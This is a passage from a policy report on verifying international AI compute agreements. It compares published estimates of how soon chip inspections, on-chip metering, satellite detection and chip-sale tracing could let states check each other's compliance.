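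Proving a violation may not establish who was responsible. If a cloud company owned the four units, a customer might have broken the rule without the company knowing. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring cloud companies and host governments to report violations. A prompt report would suggest that the customer was responsible, and a failure to report would suggest that the company or government with that duty was involved.

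### How soon states could rely on such a system

Published judgments on feasibility differ, mainly because they concern different questions. Ansari considers physical inspection ready for use, but finds the methods that would best verify a treaty without constant inspection much less mature. These methods include meters built into chips and cryptographic proof of how a developer trained a model. Ansari estimates that the most important of them would take six to eight years or more in total, including about four to get the new chips into wide use.

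Harack and colleagues think rules on computations in data centers can't be verified today but could be after five years of serious effort. The obstacle is proving what happened inside the chips without exposing secrets. They think separate devices on the network could be ready within months if governments made a focused effort, whereas new features in the chips would take years. For their estimate, they deliberately assume difficult conditions, including that AI can be trained efficiently across many small data centers.

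Baker and colleagues reach a similar conclusion after 18 interviews with experts. They found plausible solutions to every technical obstacle they identified, but expect both on-chip and off-chip methods to remain possible to circumvent until research and infrastructure progress substantially. Whistleblower programs and interviews could start sooner.

In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) give the most confident assessment of declared sites. They expect resident inspectors, cameras, measurements and repeated computations to control monitored chips in combination, with a complete shutdown as the last resort. Their assessment is persuasive as long as the owner or its government allows the shutdown. They say little about a state that expels the inspectors, and do not examine how the United States and China would check each other's enforcement.

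Ansari describes Brundage and colleagues' four-level scale for AI audits, whose top level combines short-notice inspections, hardware attestation, destructive tests and continuous monitoring. Brundage and colleagues judged this level not yet feasible, either technically or organizationally. Ansari sets a lower standard, under which checks should make cheating more expensive than compliance for companies and ensure that a state's attack on its own chips leaves evidence inspectors can find.

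The four-unit site requires less verification than most of these proposals call for. States could probably count its servers, trace its cables and seal its switches now. Those checks would be worthwhile against a company, but using the site's checks against a state would first require trials of how the taps are installed, how independent the guards are and how well the shielding works.

### Who would inspect, and the sites they would miss

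Koopmanschap and Barten compare eight proposals for international rules on AI, four of which are more or less complete agreements. Three of those four include on-site inspectors, and two also include challenge inspections. Under the 2025 draft by Scher and colleagues, for example, parties would gather their chips in monitored facilities and initially give inspectors continuing physical access to them. If monitoring could not provide enough assurance, the chips would be switched off and inspectors would verify that they stayed off.

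The inspectors could work for an international body. Ansari describes Belfield's proposal for an International AI Agency modeled on the IAEA, along with a treaty on advanced chips modeled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Alternatively, the parties could inspect each other, as the United States and the Soviet Union did. Baker and colleagues think that owners would more readily trust a third party not to steal secrets, but that a third party would take longer to set up and would lack a major state's intelligence services. As a compromise, they suggest that a national verification office hire citizens of other countries to conduct interviews.

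Inspectors at the four-unit site can learn nothing about a fifth unit in another town. Koopmanschap and Barten consider hidden sites the weakest point of any agreement that depends on controlling hardware. Satellites can reliably find data centers that draw more than about 10 megawatts, mostly by their cooling equipment. The software behind this estimate missed all four smaller facilities it was tested on. At the power use of NVIDIA's 72-GPU racks, the four units would draw about 3.8 megawatts before cooling, so an exact copy of the site could escape notice.

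Records of chip sales narrow the search. Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of 20.2 million advanced AI chips to their owners, and Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace most of the rest. They estimate that roughly a million would remain unaccounted for, enough by chip count for more than 400 sites like this one. If an agreement tracked every new chip from the factory, investigators would have to search only for chips made before it began.
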